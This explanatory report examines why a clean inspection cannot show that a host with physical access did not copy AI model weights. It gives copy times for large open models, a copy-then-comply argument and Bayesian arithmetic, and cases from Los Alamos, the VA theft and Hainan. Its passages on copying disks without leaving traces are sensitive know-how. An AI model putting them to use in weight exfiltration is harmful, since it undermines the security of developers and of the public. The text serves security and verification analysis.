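# Why the absence of copies of model weights cannot be verified after physical access

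## How weights are copied, and what an inspection can conclude from finding nothing

Model weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that an AI model acquires during training. A large language model consists of billions or trillions of weights and a description of the calculation that uses them. The description is short and often public. Nearly everything the developer paid for is in the weights. Anyone who has them, suitable chips and widely available software can run the model without the developer's help or permission. On a computer, the weights are an ordinary file or a folder of files.

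Developers run frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time, in large data centers. Some of these are in other countries, in buildings that someone else owns and guards. The holder is the party with physical possession of the hardware. The inspector, perhaps the developer or its government, is the party that wants to know whether the holder made or kept a copy of the weights. A holder can copy the file without changing the original, then let the inspector look at anything it asks to see. Finding nothing wrong is therefore usually only weak evidence that no copy exists, and sometimes no evidence at all.

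### Where the file sits

*Breaking the Ice* (Kabakibo, Trivedi and Wang, 2026) analyzes the start-up of vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. vLLM first builds the empty structure of the model in memory, which takes about a tenth of a second whatever the model's size. It then reads the weight files from beginning to end, as a program would read any other file, and moves the weights into the memory of the accelerators, the specialized chips (mostly GPUs) that do the arithmetic. Loading time grows in direct proportion to file size.

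The weights pass through the server's main memory on their way from disk to accelerator, and they tend to stay there because operating systems keep recently read files in spare memory in case a program needs them again. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a timing test of this effect on a small model of 16.38 GB. The model took 11.07 seconds to start from a shared network store and 10.90 seconds from local storage. The times were nearly equal because both starts read the weights from main memory, where an earlier read had left them. After the experimenters cleared the cached files from memory, a start took between 138 and 201 seconds. A machine that runs a model will therefore often hold the weights on disk, in main memory and on the accelerators at once, even if nobody chose to keep a copy in main memory.

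Making further copies is routine. According to *FlashBoot* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a service loads its model again when it starts, when rising demand requires more machines, and when a machine fails. The system described in the paper copies a loaded model with 1.6 trillion parameters directly from one machine's accelerators to those of every machine in a chain in about 0.32 seconds. Training also produces copies, because developers save the model's state at intervals. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which documents a family of open models, lists 68 of these checkpoints for the largest model. If each is as large as the final file, together they take up about 50 TB.

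Large reads and large files are normal in a training cluster, so an inspector would struggle to notice one that shouldn't be there. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a cluster of 504 GPUs whose storage delivered an average of 150.8 GB per second while training jobs restarted, and a restart typically spent half an hour loading. At that rate, reading a terabyte takes less than seven seconds. The data in the cluster's storage grew from 450 to 963 TB over 55 days, so one extra terabyte would have been about a thousandth of the final total.

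Copying model weights leaves the original file unchanged. The copier reads the pattern of ones and zeros on one disk and writes the same pattern somewhere else. The copy contains the same numbers and runs just as well. The operating system may record the read in an access log or a last-opened date. But these records are stored separately from the weights, on equipment the holder controls, and a disk can be read without going through the operating system, as forensic examiners do when they image a suspect's drive.

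### How long a copy takes

The leading American companies do not publish the size of their models, so the best public guide is the largest open-weight models, which anyone can download. In July 2025 the programmer Willison gave the size of Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as 958.52 GB, and thought it might be the largest open model so far (*moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct*, 2025). A year later he gave the size of its successor as 1.56 TB (*moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, 2026). *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the top open models at around 1 TB, which is a convenient round figure, though the largest model now exceeds it.

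A model's file size is its number of parameters times the space each one takes. In an example from Kabakibo and colleagues, 1.8 billion parameters at 2 bytes each make 3.6 GB. The largest K2-Horizon model has 375 billion parameters and a 758 GB file, which is also 2 bytes each. Kimi K3 has more than seven times as many parameters, but its file is only about twice as large because its weights use a 4-bit format, according to the model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. The number of parameters alone is therefore a poor guide to how long a copy takes.

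The table gives copying times at 200 MB a second, roughly what an ordinary hard disk can sustain, and at 5 GB a second, which a good solid-state drive can reach. The sizes for the Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM models come from *Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control* (Yuan, Xi and Liu, 2026), which takes them from the officially released files.

| Model | Parameters | File size | At 200 MB/s | At 5 GB/s |
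|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,560 GB | 130 minutes | 5.2 minutes |
| Round figure | – | 1,000 GB | 83 minutes | 3.3 minutes |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.7 trillion | 893 GB | 74 minutes | 3.0 minutes |
| K2-Horizon (largest) | 375 billion | 758 GB | 63 minutes | 2.5 minutes |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 756 GB | 63 minutes | 2.5 minutes |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 284 billion | 167 GB | 14 minutes | 33 seconds |

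These times assume a single drive, but someone in a hurry can split the file across several. Yuan and colleagues divide Kimi K3 evenly over 32 accelerators, or 48.75 GB each. The slow disk takes about four minutes to copy a piece of that size, so 32 cheap drives working in parallel could copy the whole model in the same time. A thief who accepts a small loss of quality can also make the weights much smaller before moving them.

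Brief access is therefore only weak evidence that no copy was made. A holder who had sole access to the machines for an afternoon could have copied the weights many times, and one who had five minutes might have managed it with some preparation. The copy can be carried out of the building on a drive small enough to fit in a shirt pocket.

### Copy first, then comply

Suppose an inspector may use any test it likes, including checking the file against a known fingerprint, searching the building, reading the logs, questioning the staff under oath and coming back unannounced. An honest holder never copies the weights. A holder using a strategy called copy-then-comply copies the file to a drive before the inspector arrives and puts the drive somewhere the inspection will not reach. From then on it does exactly what the honest holder does. It gives the inspector the same access, shows the same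 logs and, if the agreement calls for it, deletes the original in front of witnesses.

Copying leaves the original unchanged, so the file on the disk is the same whether or not the holder copied it. The inspector cannot reach the drive that holds the copy, and the copier is assumed to behave afterwards exactly as an honest holder would. The inspector therefore sees the same things in both cases. Any test, however elaborate, is a rule for getting from those observations to a verdict, so a test that passes the honest holder must also pass the copier.

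Choosing at random which rooms to search and which employees to question does not help the inspector. Any given selection turns up the same thing at both sites, so the honest holder and the copier are equally likely to fail. An inspector could tighten the standard until some copiers failed, but honest holders would then fail at the same rate. Better instruments have the same limitation. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file, can show beyond reasonable doubt that the original is intact, but copying leaves the original intact too.

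Inspections are useful because people with secrets make mistakes. A technician may forget to clean a log that would look different at an honest site, an engineer who knows about the drive may inform on the holder, or the holder may get greedy and start selling access to the model. In each case, the inspector succeeds because the holder either left a trace when it copied the weights or failed to comply afterwards. No test can detect a copy kept by a holder that makes no such mistake, and an inspector cannot tell from a clean result which kind of holder it is dealing with.

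An inspector can conclude that no copy exists only by assuming either that the holder had no opportunity to make one or that there is no hidden medium containing one. The holder had no opportunity if the inspector's own people stood beside the machine from before the weights arrived until after the disk was blank, and watched every cable. There is no hidden medium if nothing able to hold a terabyte could leave the room, and the inspector has since searched every part of it. People do guard things this closely, but the inspector has to arrange it in advance. If nobody watched for an hour, examining the disk later cannot show whether the weights were copied during that hour, and the holder is the one who has the logs for it.

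Arms inspectors face the same difficulty when they try to verify a declaration's completeness (whether it leaves anything out) as well as its correctness (whether what it lists is accurate). A holder that declares four copies and produces four has made a correct declaration, but if a fifth exists, checking the four more thoroughly will not reveal it.

### What a clean result is worth

With an imperfect holder the matter becomes one of degree, and there is a standard piece of probability theory for it. Write $p$ for the probability, before the inspection, that the holder made a copy. Write $d$ for the detection probability, the chance that the inspection turns up a sign of copying if copying took place. Assume for now that there are no false alarms, so that an honest holder always passes. By Bayes' rule the probability of a copy after a clean inspection is

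$$P(\text{copy} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)}.$$

Suppose there are 1,000 holders and $p$ is 10%, so 100 of them made a copy and 900 did not. An excellent inspection, with $d = 0.9$, catches 90 of the copiers and misses 10. Those 10 pass along with the 900 honest holders, so the chance that a holder who passed has a copy is 10 in 910, or 1.1%. With a poor inspection, $d = 0.1$, 90 copiers pass and the chance is 90 in 990, or 9.1%. With $d = 0$, everyone passes and the chance is 10%, the same as before the inspection.

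An inspection that finds nothing multiplies the odds that a copy exists by $1-d$, where $d$ is the probability of detecting a copy if there is one. To lower the probability of a copy from 10% to 0.1%, an inspector needs a $d$ of about 99%.

The formula also explains why a clean inspection seldom settles a dispute. Suppose one government thinks there is a 50% chance that the holder made a copy, and another thinks the chance is 1%. After a clean inspection with $d = 0.1$, the first government's estimate falls to 47% and the second's to 0.9%. Both can say that the result supports their original view. A better inspection, with $d = 0.9$, would bring them closer by lowering the first government's estimate to about 9%.

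Without the assumption about false alarms, honest holders fail with probability $f$, and the term $1-p$ in the denominator becomes $(1-p)(1-f)$. Under copy-then-comply the two kinds of holder fail equally often, so $f = d$. The factor $1-d$ then appears in every term and cancels, leaving $p$. Against a perfect copier, a clean result therefore does not change the inspector's original estimate, however many holders the test rejects.

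Searchers used the same arithmetic to find Air France Flight 447, which crashed in the Atlantic on June 1, 2009. By the summer of 2010, several searches had failed to locate the wreck. Stone, Keller and colleagues then mapped where it probably lay, as they describe in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (2014). They scattered 75,000 points over the possible area and gave each one a weight. For each failed search, they multiplied the weight of each point by one minus the chance that the search would have found a wreck there, then rescaled the weights to add up to one again. Points in well-searched water lost most of their weight, while unsearched points gained weight. The next expedition used the map and found the wreck after a week, some 14,000 feet down.

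*Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (2014), a commentary on that work, points out that an early search using underwater microphones to listen for the flight recorders' beacons appears from the maps to have already passed over the crash site without detecting anything. If the analysts had treated that area as cleared, which means setting $d$ to 1, ships following the map would have searched elsewhere.

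Still, an inspector looking for a copy of a file has a harder job than the searchers had. The aircraft had reported its position by satellite about four minutes before its last message, and the French investigators worked out that it could not have come down more than 40 nautical miles from there. The searchers could therefore assign all the probability to that circle, and when they searched one part and found nothing, the probability that the wreck was in the rest went up. An inspector has no such boundary, because someone may have carried a drive out of the building. The holder of a copy can also find out what inspectors look for and choose a hiding place to suit, whereas nobody had hidden the wreck from the sonar. The relevant value of $d$ is therefore the one for the place a well-informed holder would pick, and this may be close to zero.

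It is also hard to know $d$. Stone and colleagues remark that analysts must often rely on subjective estimates of what their sensors can detect, because nobody has tested the sensors against the object in question. For hidden weights, the inspector could run exercises in which colleagues hide a copy and a team tries to find it. This would be better than guessing, but the results would depend on how well the colleagues hide the copy, and a state's intelligence service may be better at hiding one.

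### Ten inspections instead of one

Several weak inspections can together provide strong evidence if they are independent. If each of ten inspections has an independent 30% chance of catching a copier ($d = 0.3$), a copier passes all ten with probability $0.7^{10} \approx 0.028$. Fewer than three of the 100 copiers would go undetected, so if all ten inspections find nothing, the probability of a copy falls from 10% to 0.3%.

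Suppose instead that three copiers in ten keep the drive on the premises, where an inspector always finds it, and the other seven keep it at somebody's house, where no inspector goes. A single inspection still has $d = 0.3$. The first inspection catches 30 of the 100 copiers, and the next nine catch nobody, because the remaining 70 keep their drives where no inspector goes. The probability of a copy is 70 in 970, or 7.2%, after one inspection, and it stays the same after ten or a thousand.

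Real inspections probably fall between these extremes, and even a modest chance of a common weakness limits how much repeated inspections can show. If the ten inspections are independent, as in the favorable case, except for a 10% chance that a copier has found a way around all of them, the probability that a copy exists after ten clean results is 1.4% instead of 0.3%. Further inspections of the same kind cannot bring it below 1.1%.

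*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) studies this effect in archaeological finds, legal evidence, and the tests that cryptographic software uses to decide whether a large number is prime. In each case, it allows for a small probability that the whole procedure has failed systematically. Even a surprisingly low rate of such failure makes high confidence very hard to reach. The usual analysis of the prime-number tests multiplies many small error rates together, and the paper finds that this understates the rate of missed errors by a factor of as much as $2^{80}$. It also finds that a long run of unanimous results can lower confidence, because a broken procedure tends to produce unanimity.

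An inspector who can afford ten visits therefore learns more from using ten different methods than from repeating one. Searching the building, tracing purchases of storage drives and interviewing former employees have different weaknesses, and a holder hiding a copy has to evade all of them. Using different methods helps against ordinary holders, but not against one that copied the weights before any of these checks began, put the drive where none of the methods can reach it, and told nobody who might talk.

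### Whether anyone can prove a negative

People often say that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, or that nobody can prove a negative. Whether the first saying holds depends on $d$. If nobody has looked, or if the search would have come up empty whether or not there was a copy, the probability of a copy doesn't change. If a copy would very likely have left a sign and a competent search found none, that is evidence of absence, and it can be strong. For example, doctors who follow thousands of patients on a new drug and see no harm have learned that the drug is fairly safe, because harm would have shown up.

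Negatives can be proved, despite the saying that they can't. Euclid proved that there is no largest prime number, and anyone who opens a refrigerator can establish that there is no turkey in it. If this falls short of proof because eyes can deceive, then nobody can prove that there *is* a turkey either. Similarly, an inspector who reads every cell of a particular drive and finds nothing but zeros has shown that the drive does not contain the weights. The inspector cannot prove that there is no copy anywhere, because that claim also covers every drive the inspector has never heard of.

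This is hard on honest holders. Lawyers have long used the term *probatio diabolica*, or the devil's proof, for a demand to prove something that nobody could prove, and legal systems have two usual remedies. One is to shift the burden of proof to the other side. That does little good here, because the inspector cannot prove that a well-hidden copy exists any more than the holder can prove that it doesn't, so the shift only changes who loses when both fail. The other remedy is to give the party who lacks information a right to obtain it from the party who has it. For weights, this means access to sites, records and people, which raises $d$ by an amount that depends on how far the access extends.

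### Four different claims

After someone else has had possession of model weights, "the weights are safe" can mean at least four things, and distinguishing them avoids a lot of confusion.

The weakest claim is *no sign found*, meaning that the inspector looked and saw nothing. It is easy to establish and to overrate. Its value depends on the probability that the inspection would have detected a copy, so whoever makes the claim should also state what the inspector examined and what kinds of copy would have gone unnoticed.

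*No opportunity* means that the holder never had the access or the time to copy the weights, because custody was unbroken. The evidence is guards, seals and cameras that were in place before the weights arrived and were controlled by someone other than the holder. At 5 GB a second, copying a terabyte takes a little over three minutes, so a custody record with a gap that long does not support the claim, however good the rest of it is. Even a perfect record covers only this holder, and someone else may have stolen the same weights from the developer earlier.

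A claim of *no usable copy* is compatible with the holder having copied everything, provided the material is encrypted and the holder never had the key. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (Oesch, Weber and colleagues, 2026) discusses models inside drones, medical monitors and other devices that an enemy might capture. It distinguishes copying a locked model from recovering usable weights and from querying the captured device. A lock may stop the copied file from working elsewhere but leave the other two routes open. The paper also warns that a model encrypted in storage can still expose its parameters while it runs, because the chip has to do arithmetic on the actual numbers. The claim therefore depends on the hardware, such as chips that encrypt their memory, as well as on the cipher. It still rules out a moment of copying, in this case any moment when the holder could access the *readable*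 weights. It must also remain true, because an encrypted file keeps indefinitely and the holder will have a usable copy if the key leaks in five years.

The strongest claim is that *no copy exists* anywhere. It is the claim a worried government would most like to hear, but unlike the others, it can be true even though nobody can show it. If a holder spent one unwatched hour with the machine and didn't copy the file, it could truthfully say that it has no copy, but a holder that had copied the file could offer the inspector the same evidence.

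## Two storage devices that were lost and recovered: Los Alamos in 2000 and Veterans Affairs in 2006

Los Alamos in 2000 and the Department of Veterans Affairs in 2006 each lost storage devices containing sensitive data and recovered them weeks later. Both times, the FBI examined the original devices and reported no sign that the data had been copied. The strength of this evidence depended less on the examination than on who might have had the devices.

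### The drives behind the copy machine

The Nuclear Emergency Search Team, or NEST, is a group of American weapons scientists who would try to disable a terrorist's nuclear bomb. In 2000 its members at Los Alamos National Laboratory kept two removable hard drives, each about the size of a deck of cards, in a vault in X Division, where the lab designs weapons. The drives held diagrams and other details of American, Russian, Chinese and French weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times's *Lost Los Alamos Hard Drives Found Behind Lab Copier*. On May 7, with a wildfire approaching, two team members went to fetch equipment from the vault and found the drives gone. They took 24 days to tell their superiors. On June 16 investigators found both drives behind a photocopier down the hall, in a room they had already searched repeatedly.

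Nobody could establish how long the drives had been missing. Someone recorded seeing them in an inventory on April 7, but the FBI settled on March 28 as the likely date of the loss, which would mean the inventory was wrong (Orr, *Hard drives probably disappeared in March, FBI says*). The energy secretary asked Howard Baker, a former senator, and Lee Hamilton, a former congressman, to review the incident. In *Science and Security in the Service of the Nation* (2000), they wrote that the drives had been missing for at least six weeks and quite possibly five months. Twenty-six people could enter the vault without restriction, and the lab kept no record of what anyone took out.

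Officials at first hoped that an electronic examination of the drives would show whether anyone had copied the contents, and one expected an answer within about a day, according to NNBW's *Computer hard drives examined for signs they were compromised*. Steven Aftergood, who studied government secrecy at the Federation of American Scientists, told Kestenbaum (2000), in *Missing Hard Drives Found at Los Alamos National Laboratory*, that such analysis is difficult, though the drives might bear fingerprints or marks from a particular laptop. He also thought the drives would have been easy to copy. They were made to plug into a laptop and work at once because the team needed the data in an emergency, and he doubted that anyone had encrypted them.

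Energy Secretary Bill Richardson told the Senate on June 21 that the drives were authentic (*Prepared Statement of Secretary of Energy Bill Richardson*, 2000). The FBI had so far found no evidence of espionage or that the drives had left X Division. It had found fingerprints on their wrappings, but these were a weak clue because the people under suspicion handled the drives as part of their job. The lab's director, John Browne, conceded to the same committee that one of the 26 could have taken the drives home and copied them without anyone knowing. Orr reported that Browne thought copying them on-site was impossible because of new limits on moving large files from classified computers to unclassified ones. Those limits seem unlikely to have stopped someone from plugging a drive into their own laptop.

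The FBI closed the case in January 2001 without determining who moved the drives or finding evidence that national security had been compromised, according to Nextgov's *FBI ends Los Alamos investigation* (2001). The previous September, Baker and Hamilton had said they did not know whether the drives had been lost, misplaced or stolen, or whether they had been behind the copier all along. They added, "we do not know what happened to them while they were missing."

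The official theory was that somebody misplaced the drives, panicked and put them back. This is plausible, because the lab was still in turmoil over Wen Ho Lee, a scientist charged with downloading nuclear secrets, and an employee had good reason to fear admitting a mistake. The drives' absence for weeks also suggests a blunder, since a spy among the 26 could have borrowed them, copied them and returned them the same afternoon. With no sign-out log, nobody would have noticed. That worst case would have prompted no investigation. If one of the 26 had copied the drives in 1999, the FBI's work in 2000 would probably not have revealed it.

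The drives, each the size of a deck of cards, were found behind a photocopier in a room that had been searched several times. Either the searchers had overlooked them, in which case an ordinary search was less likely to detect them than one would expect, or someone put them there during the investigation. In the second case, that person had controlled the evidence and had time to prepare it, for instance by wiping off fingerprints.

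The best evidence of what happened to the drives was probably somebody's memory. Several employees gave conflicting statements, and the authorities responded with polygraphs and a grand jury. One employee told Baker and Hamilton that anyone who wanted the truth should offer an amnesty with a reasonable punishment. The two reviewers did not endorse an amnesty, but warned that people who fear prison for a security error will not volunteer information about it.

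Los Alamos could claim only *no sign found*. It could not claim *no opportunity*, because 26 people had gone in and out of an unlogged vault over a period that nobody could date. If Aftergood was right about the encryption, it could not claim *no usable copy* either. Richard Shelby, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, reached the conclusion that security officers usually reach, telling the Los Angeles Times that once such drives leave your control, "you have to presume that they have been compromised." Afterwards, Browne ordered handprint readers for the vaults and a record of everything removed, which would help to show *no opportunity* next time. Richardson announced encryption for data of this kind, which would help to show *no usable copy*.

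### A burglary in Maryland

On May 3, 2006, burglars broke into the Maryland home of a data analyst at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) and took a laptop and an external hard drive. The equipment held the names, birth dates and Social Security numbers of up to 26.5 million people, mostly veterans. According to the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Issues Related to the Loss of VA Information* (2006), the VA data was only on the external drive, where the analyst had stored it without encryption or a password for a project he worked on at home.

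The equipment was recovered on June 28. A man had bought it near a subway station outside Washington, at a market where people sell goods off the back of a truck, according to The Register's *Stolen VA laptop sold off 'back of a truck'* (2006). He later saw a supermarket flyer asking for its return, checked the serial numbers, and arranged to hand it over through a friend in the US Park Police. There was a $50,000 reward. The drive had been out of the analyst's hands for eight weeks, in the possession of the thieves, the buyer and perhaps others.

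The day after the recovery, the FBI's Baltimore office announced that a preliminary review had found the data intact and that it "has not been accessed since it was stolen," as Yen quoted in *Stolen laptop recovered*. More tests were still to come. Finding the data intact did not rule out copying, since copying leaves a database unchanged. The FBI also stated without qualification that the data had not been accessed, though that claim covered eight weeks when it did not have the drive.

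Two weeks later, on July 11, the inspector general used more careful wording, writing that his office and the FBI were "highly confident" that nobody had compromised the files. He based this on the forensic examinations and "all the facts gathered thus far during the investigation." He cited both again on July 20 in the *Statement of George J. Opfer* (2006) to a Senate committee.

Other officials expressed the same confidence but left out half of the grounds for it. On July 17, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center announced in *Theft of Data from the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA)* (2006) that forensic examinations indicated the data "has not been compromised in any way." The Department of Veterans Affairs' public question-and-answer page, *Latest Information on Veterans Affairs Data Security*, credited the FBI with "a high degree of confidence through forensic testing." A veteran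 reading these statements would have thought that a laboratory had examined the drive and could tell that nobody had copied it.

Abramson reported in *Stolen Laptop with Veterans' Information Returned* that the secretary of veterans affairs had asked Congress for $160 million to monitor veterans' credit for a year. After the laptop was returned, the department cited the FBI's confidence and decided that individual monitoring was no longer necessary. It still hired a company to look for patterns of misuse across the whole group, which was cheaper. This was sensible because misuse could be detected even if the copying had left no trace on the drive.

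Outside experts objected at once. Beryl Howell of the forensics firm Stroz Friedberg told Abramson that examiners have methods designed to copy a storage device without altering the files or even the metadata, and that a clever thief could use them too. On a security mailing list, a participant signing as Jeremy guessed that the FBI had only checked whether the files' access dates had changed. If so, he wrote, the check could rule out only an inept intruder.

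### What reading a disk leaves behind

Jeremy's joke fairly summarizes how the traces work. A computer in ordinary use constantly writes to its disk, even when the user only wants to look at something. *A Strategy for Testing Hardware Write Block Devices* (2006), a paper from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports an experiment in which an instrument attached to the cable between computer and disk counted the write commands. Windows XP sent 967 while starting up and another 272 while shutting down. A version of Red Hat Linux sent 759 at start-up alone. DOS, an older operating system, sent none.

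Just turning the stolen laptop on and off again would have made more than a thousand small changes, many of them in dated logs and system files. Opening a document usually leaves a date as well, because many systems record when someone last opened each file. Such a date after May 3 is good evidence that somebody used the laptop, and an examiner who finds none can be fairly sure that nobody used it in the ordinary way.

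A thief can avoid all this by removing the disk from the laptop and attaching it to another computer in read-only mode, though this may leave physical traces. Kletnieks (2006), writing on the same mailing list, suggested checking the screws and connectors for tool marks. Jon O. (2006), a former forensic specialist, suggested also checking the casing of the internal drive for fingerprints, but noted that gloves would prevent them.

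Both men were working from early news reports and had the wrong device in mind. Jon O. assumed that the data was on the laptop's internal disk, and Kletnieks had read that it was on a CD. The data was on an external drive, which is easier to copy undetected. An external drive is made to be plugged in and unplugged, so nobody has to unscrew anything to connect it, and a few more scratches on the plug would prove nothing. Starting Windows would not leave the thousand writes on it either, because the computer starts from its own disk. Examining the laptop could reveal whether anyone had used it to open the external drive. But if a thief or a buyer had connected the drive to another computer, the most useful traces might well be on that computer, which the FBI would first have had to find.

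A modern drive also records how many hours it has been running, including time when the computer only reads from it. Copying a disk takes time with the power on, so a higher count could point to copying, but only if someone noted the count before the theft, and few people do. A skilled holder may also be able to change it. Fraudsters selling used Seagate drives as new first reset the ordinary counter, and buyers learned to compare it with a second, deeper log. Heise's *Even more sophisticated* describes how the fraudsters then found a way to alter the operating hours in that log too.

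### The examiner's own method

Criminal investigators also need to read a disk without changing it, because a court will want to know that the police did not alter the evidence. Just connecting a suspect's disk to a Windows computer could change something, so investigators usually use a write blocker, a small device that sits on the cable between the disk and the examiner's computer. It passes along commands to read data and returns the results, but stops any command that would change the disk. It may report that a blocked write succeeded so that the computer doesn't freeze.

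NIST's *Hardware Write Block Device (HWB) Specification* (2004) sets out four requirements for write blockers. A blocker must never send the disk a command that could modify it. It must return the data the computer requests. It must not distort information needed to find data on the disk, such as the disk's size. And it must report any errors that the disk reports. The specification counts any command that the published standards leave undefined as a modifying one, so the blocker must also stop commands whose effect is unknown.

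The devices work. The National Institute of Justice reported that, in one series of tests, a commercial device blocked every command that would have changed data on the protected disk and allowed every command to read it. A tester can confirm that the data did not change by comparing fingerprints of the whole disk computed before and after the test.

With a blocker in place, an examiner makes an image, a complete copy of the disk that includes deleted files, and does all further work on the image. The original goes back into the evidence locker unchanged, because defense lawyers could challenge any alteration. Forensic practice thus depends on being able to copy a disk without leaving a trace on the data, and a thief with the same equipment can do the same. Jericho and Lyger (2007), in *"We recovered the laptop!" ... so what?*, found it ironic that investigators would use this method to read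 a disk and then announce that nobody else had read it.

The specification doesn't cover operations inside the disk that can't be controlled through the cable, so it gives no guarantee about things like the hour counter. NIST also assumed that the person using the blocker would follow the rules. It wrote the specification to protect evidence from honest examiners' mistakes, and nothing in it helps anyone discover that a dishonest person used a blocker earlier.

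Forensic examination can often show that somebody read a disk, but it is much less able to show that nobody did, especially if the person who might have read it was careful. Jericho and Lyger also said that no forensic method can confirm that a breach did *or did not* take place, which is too strong about breaches that did. If the external drive had contained a file dated a week after the burglary, the FBI could have said with some assurance that someone had used it.

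The police at the University of California, Berkeley, worded their finding better in a similar case. In 2005 they recovered a laptop containing students' personal data, after someone had installed a new operating system and overwritten the files. In a statement quoted by The Register (2005), they said a lab analysis "could not determine" whether anyone had read the data. Their disk was in worse condition than the VA's, which no doubt made the admission easier, but analysis of an intact disk could not have ruled out a careful copy either.

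### Burglars and spies

The FBI's confidence was still reasonable if it was based on who the thieves were. Police had assumed from the start that the burglary was random. The burglars had taken other items, the equipment turned up at a street market, and nobody had reported any identity theft. In August the police arrested two 19-year-olds. They had not targeted the house and did not know what was on the drive until the news broke, according to Computerwoche's *Maryland police arrest pair in theft of VA laptop*.

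This kind of evidence lowers the estimated probability, before any examination, that somebody copied the data, because a burglar who wants to sell a laptop has no reason to copy a database he has never heard of. It also makes the examination more informative, because a curious teenager would probably open the drive by clicking on it, which leaves traces.

How much a clean examination lowers the chance that a copy exists depends on who held the drive, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose there is a 5% chance that an ordinary burglar copied the data, and an examination would detect 80% of such copying. After a clean examination, Bayes' rule puts the chance of a copy at about 1%. If a foreign intelligence service took the drive because it wanted the data, the chance that it made a copy is perhaps 95%, and an examination might detect the copying 1% of the time. After a clean examination,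 the chance of a copy is still 95%.

The FBI could not be certain whether it was dealing with the burglar or the intelligence service. Suppose it was 99% sure of the burglar and allowed 1% for the intelligence service. The overall chance of a copy is then 5.9% before the examination and 2.0% after it, so "highly confident" is a fair description of the 98% chance that no copy was made. But the intelligence service, the more dangerous of the two, accounts for about a sixth of the risk before the examination and about half afterward, because the examination detects most clumsy copying but very little skilled copying.

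The case that an ordinary burglar took the drive without knowing what it held also had weak points. The department announced the theft on May 22, and the drive came back on June 28. During those five weeks, anyone who had it and followed the news could have known that it held the records of 26.5 million people. The thieves' ignorance in early May therefore doesn't show what they or anyone else did in June. The department had also been careless with the most important evidence, which concerned who had broken in. It let 13 days pass before the local police learned that the burglars had taken VA data, and Opfer told the Senate that valuable forensic evidence was most likely lost as a result.

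The Veterans Affairs case therefore also reached *no sign found*, but there were much better reasons than at Los Alamos to think there was nothing to find. It fell far short of *no opportunity*, because the drive had spent eight weeks in unknown hands, and of *no usable copy*, because the analyst had not encrypted anything. The announcement that the data had not been compromised "in any way" amounted to a claim that *no copy exists*, which no examination of the drive could have supported.

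The suspects at Los Alamos were harder to dismiss than the two teenage burglars in the Veterans Affairs case. All 26 had security clearances and knew what was on the drives, and at least one person seems to have misled the investigators. Most of them surely had no wish to copy anything, but anyone who did would have known how to do it without being detected. The same examination that could reassure veterans was therefore much weaker evidence at Los Alamos that nothing had been copied.

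A state or company that hosts someone else's model weights differs even more from the burglar. It knows what the weights are worth, can employ disk-imaging specialists, and doesn't need to break in. If an inspector took a server from such a host and examined its disks as thoroughly as the FBI examined the VA's drive, finding no sign of copying would mostly show that the host had not been careless.

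## A surveillance aircraft in another state's hands: Hainan, 2001

Beginning in the spring of 2001, the Chinese government had a damaged American surveillance aircraft on one of its airfields for about three months. The holder was known throughout, unlike in the Los Alamos case, where nobody established who had moved the drives, or the VA case, where the drive passed through a street market.

The aircraft, a US Navy EP-3E, carried equipment for intercepting radio and radar signals. On April 1, a Chinese fighter collided with it over the South China Sea. The fighter's pilot died, and the American pilot made an emergency landing at Lingshui, a military airfield on the island of Hainan. China detained the 24 crew members for 11 days and allowed the aircraft to leave only in pieces. Technicians from Lockheed Martin, its manufacturer, were still taking it apart on June 23 and expected to finish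 by July 4. By then, the Navy and the National Security Agency (NSA) had set up a team to assess the damage. Journalists saw a redacted version of the team's July 2001 report two years after the incident. The Intercept published the full text in 2017 with its article *Snowden Documents Reveal Scope of Secrets Exposed to China*.

### Half an hour with a fire axe

The aircraft landed 29 minutes after the collision, and the crew stayed aboard for roughly another 26, according to the timeline in the U.S. Navy and NSA's *10th Anniversary Edition EP 3 Damage Assessment*. The reviewers thought this was long enough to throw everything sensitive out of a hatch. But the crew spent the first minutes preparing to bail out, and only one of them had taken part in an in-flight destruction drill. "We never practiced emergency destruction procedures for classified data," a crew member told The Intercept.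 They had no shredder, so they tore up papers by hand, and their best tool was a dull axe about 16 inches long.

The officer responsible for intercepted communications mistakenly believed that the pilot was going to ditch in the sea. Under the squadron's rules, crews were to let classified material sink with the aircraft in water more than 6,000 feet deep, so the officer kept it aboard. Operators packed some of the most sensitive documents into satchels and put them in a cabinet. Many of the crew learned that they were landing only when they saw land or heard the wheels come down.

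The aircraft carried six portable computers, including the two items that the reviewers considered the most damaging to lose.

| Computer | What the crew did | What the Americans got back | What the reviewers concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portable computer for decoding radar and missile data links | Threw it to the floor | Drive sound outside, shattered inside; two circuit boards missing | China exploited the drive, then shattered it |
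| Laptop with signal-analysis software | Stowed it undamaged | Laptop unmarked, drives shattered | China copied the drives, then destroyed them |
| Communications supervisor's laptop | Struck it with the axe | Severely damaged laptop | Possible compromise |
| Radar evaluator's laptop | Struck it with the axe | Destroyed drive, found apart from the laptop | China probably copied the drive, then destroyed it |
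| Two other radar laptops | Struck them with the axe and threw them into the sea | Nothing | China very unlikely to find them |

Better equipment might not have helped much. On the RC-135, an Air Force aircraft used for similar missions, a crew member could set the computers to overwrite their disks, but this took about three hours. Staff leaving a data center under attack may not have three hours either, and the Iranian strikes on Gulf data centers have made such an attack easier to imagine. Erasing the key to an encrypted drive takes seconds, but someone must have encrypted the drive beforehand.

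### Shattered drives

The reviewers wanted to know who had broken the drives. At a military test center, testers threw a computer of the same type to the floor, putting in new drives between rounds. They also planned to have someone weighing 180 to 200 pounds stamp on the laptops. The falls did not damage the first computer's drives, and technical experts judged that the crew had not broken the drives in the analysis laptop. The reviewers therefore believed that China had "copied the laptop's hard drives and then destroyed them."

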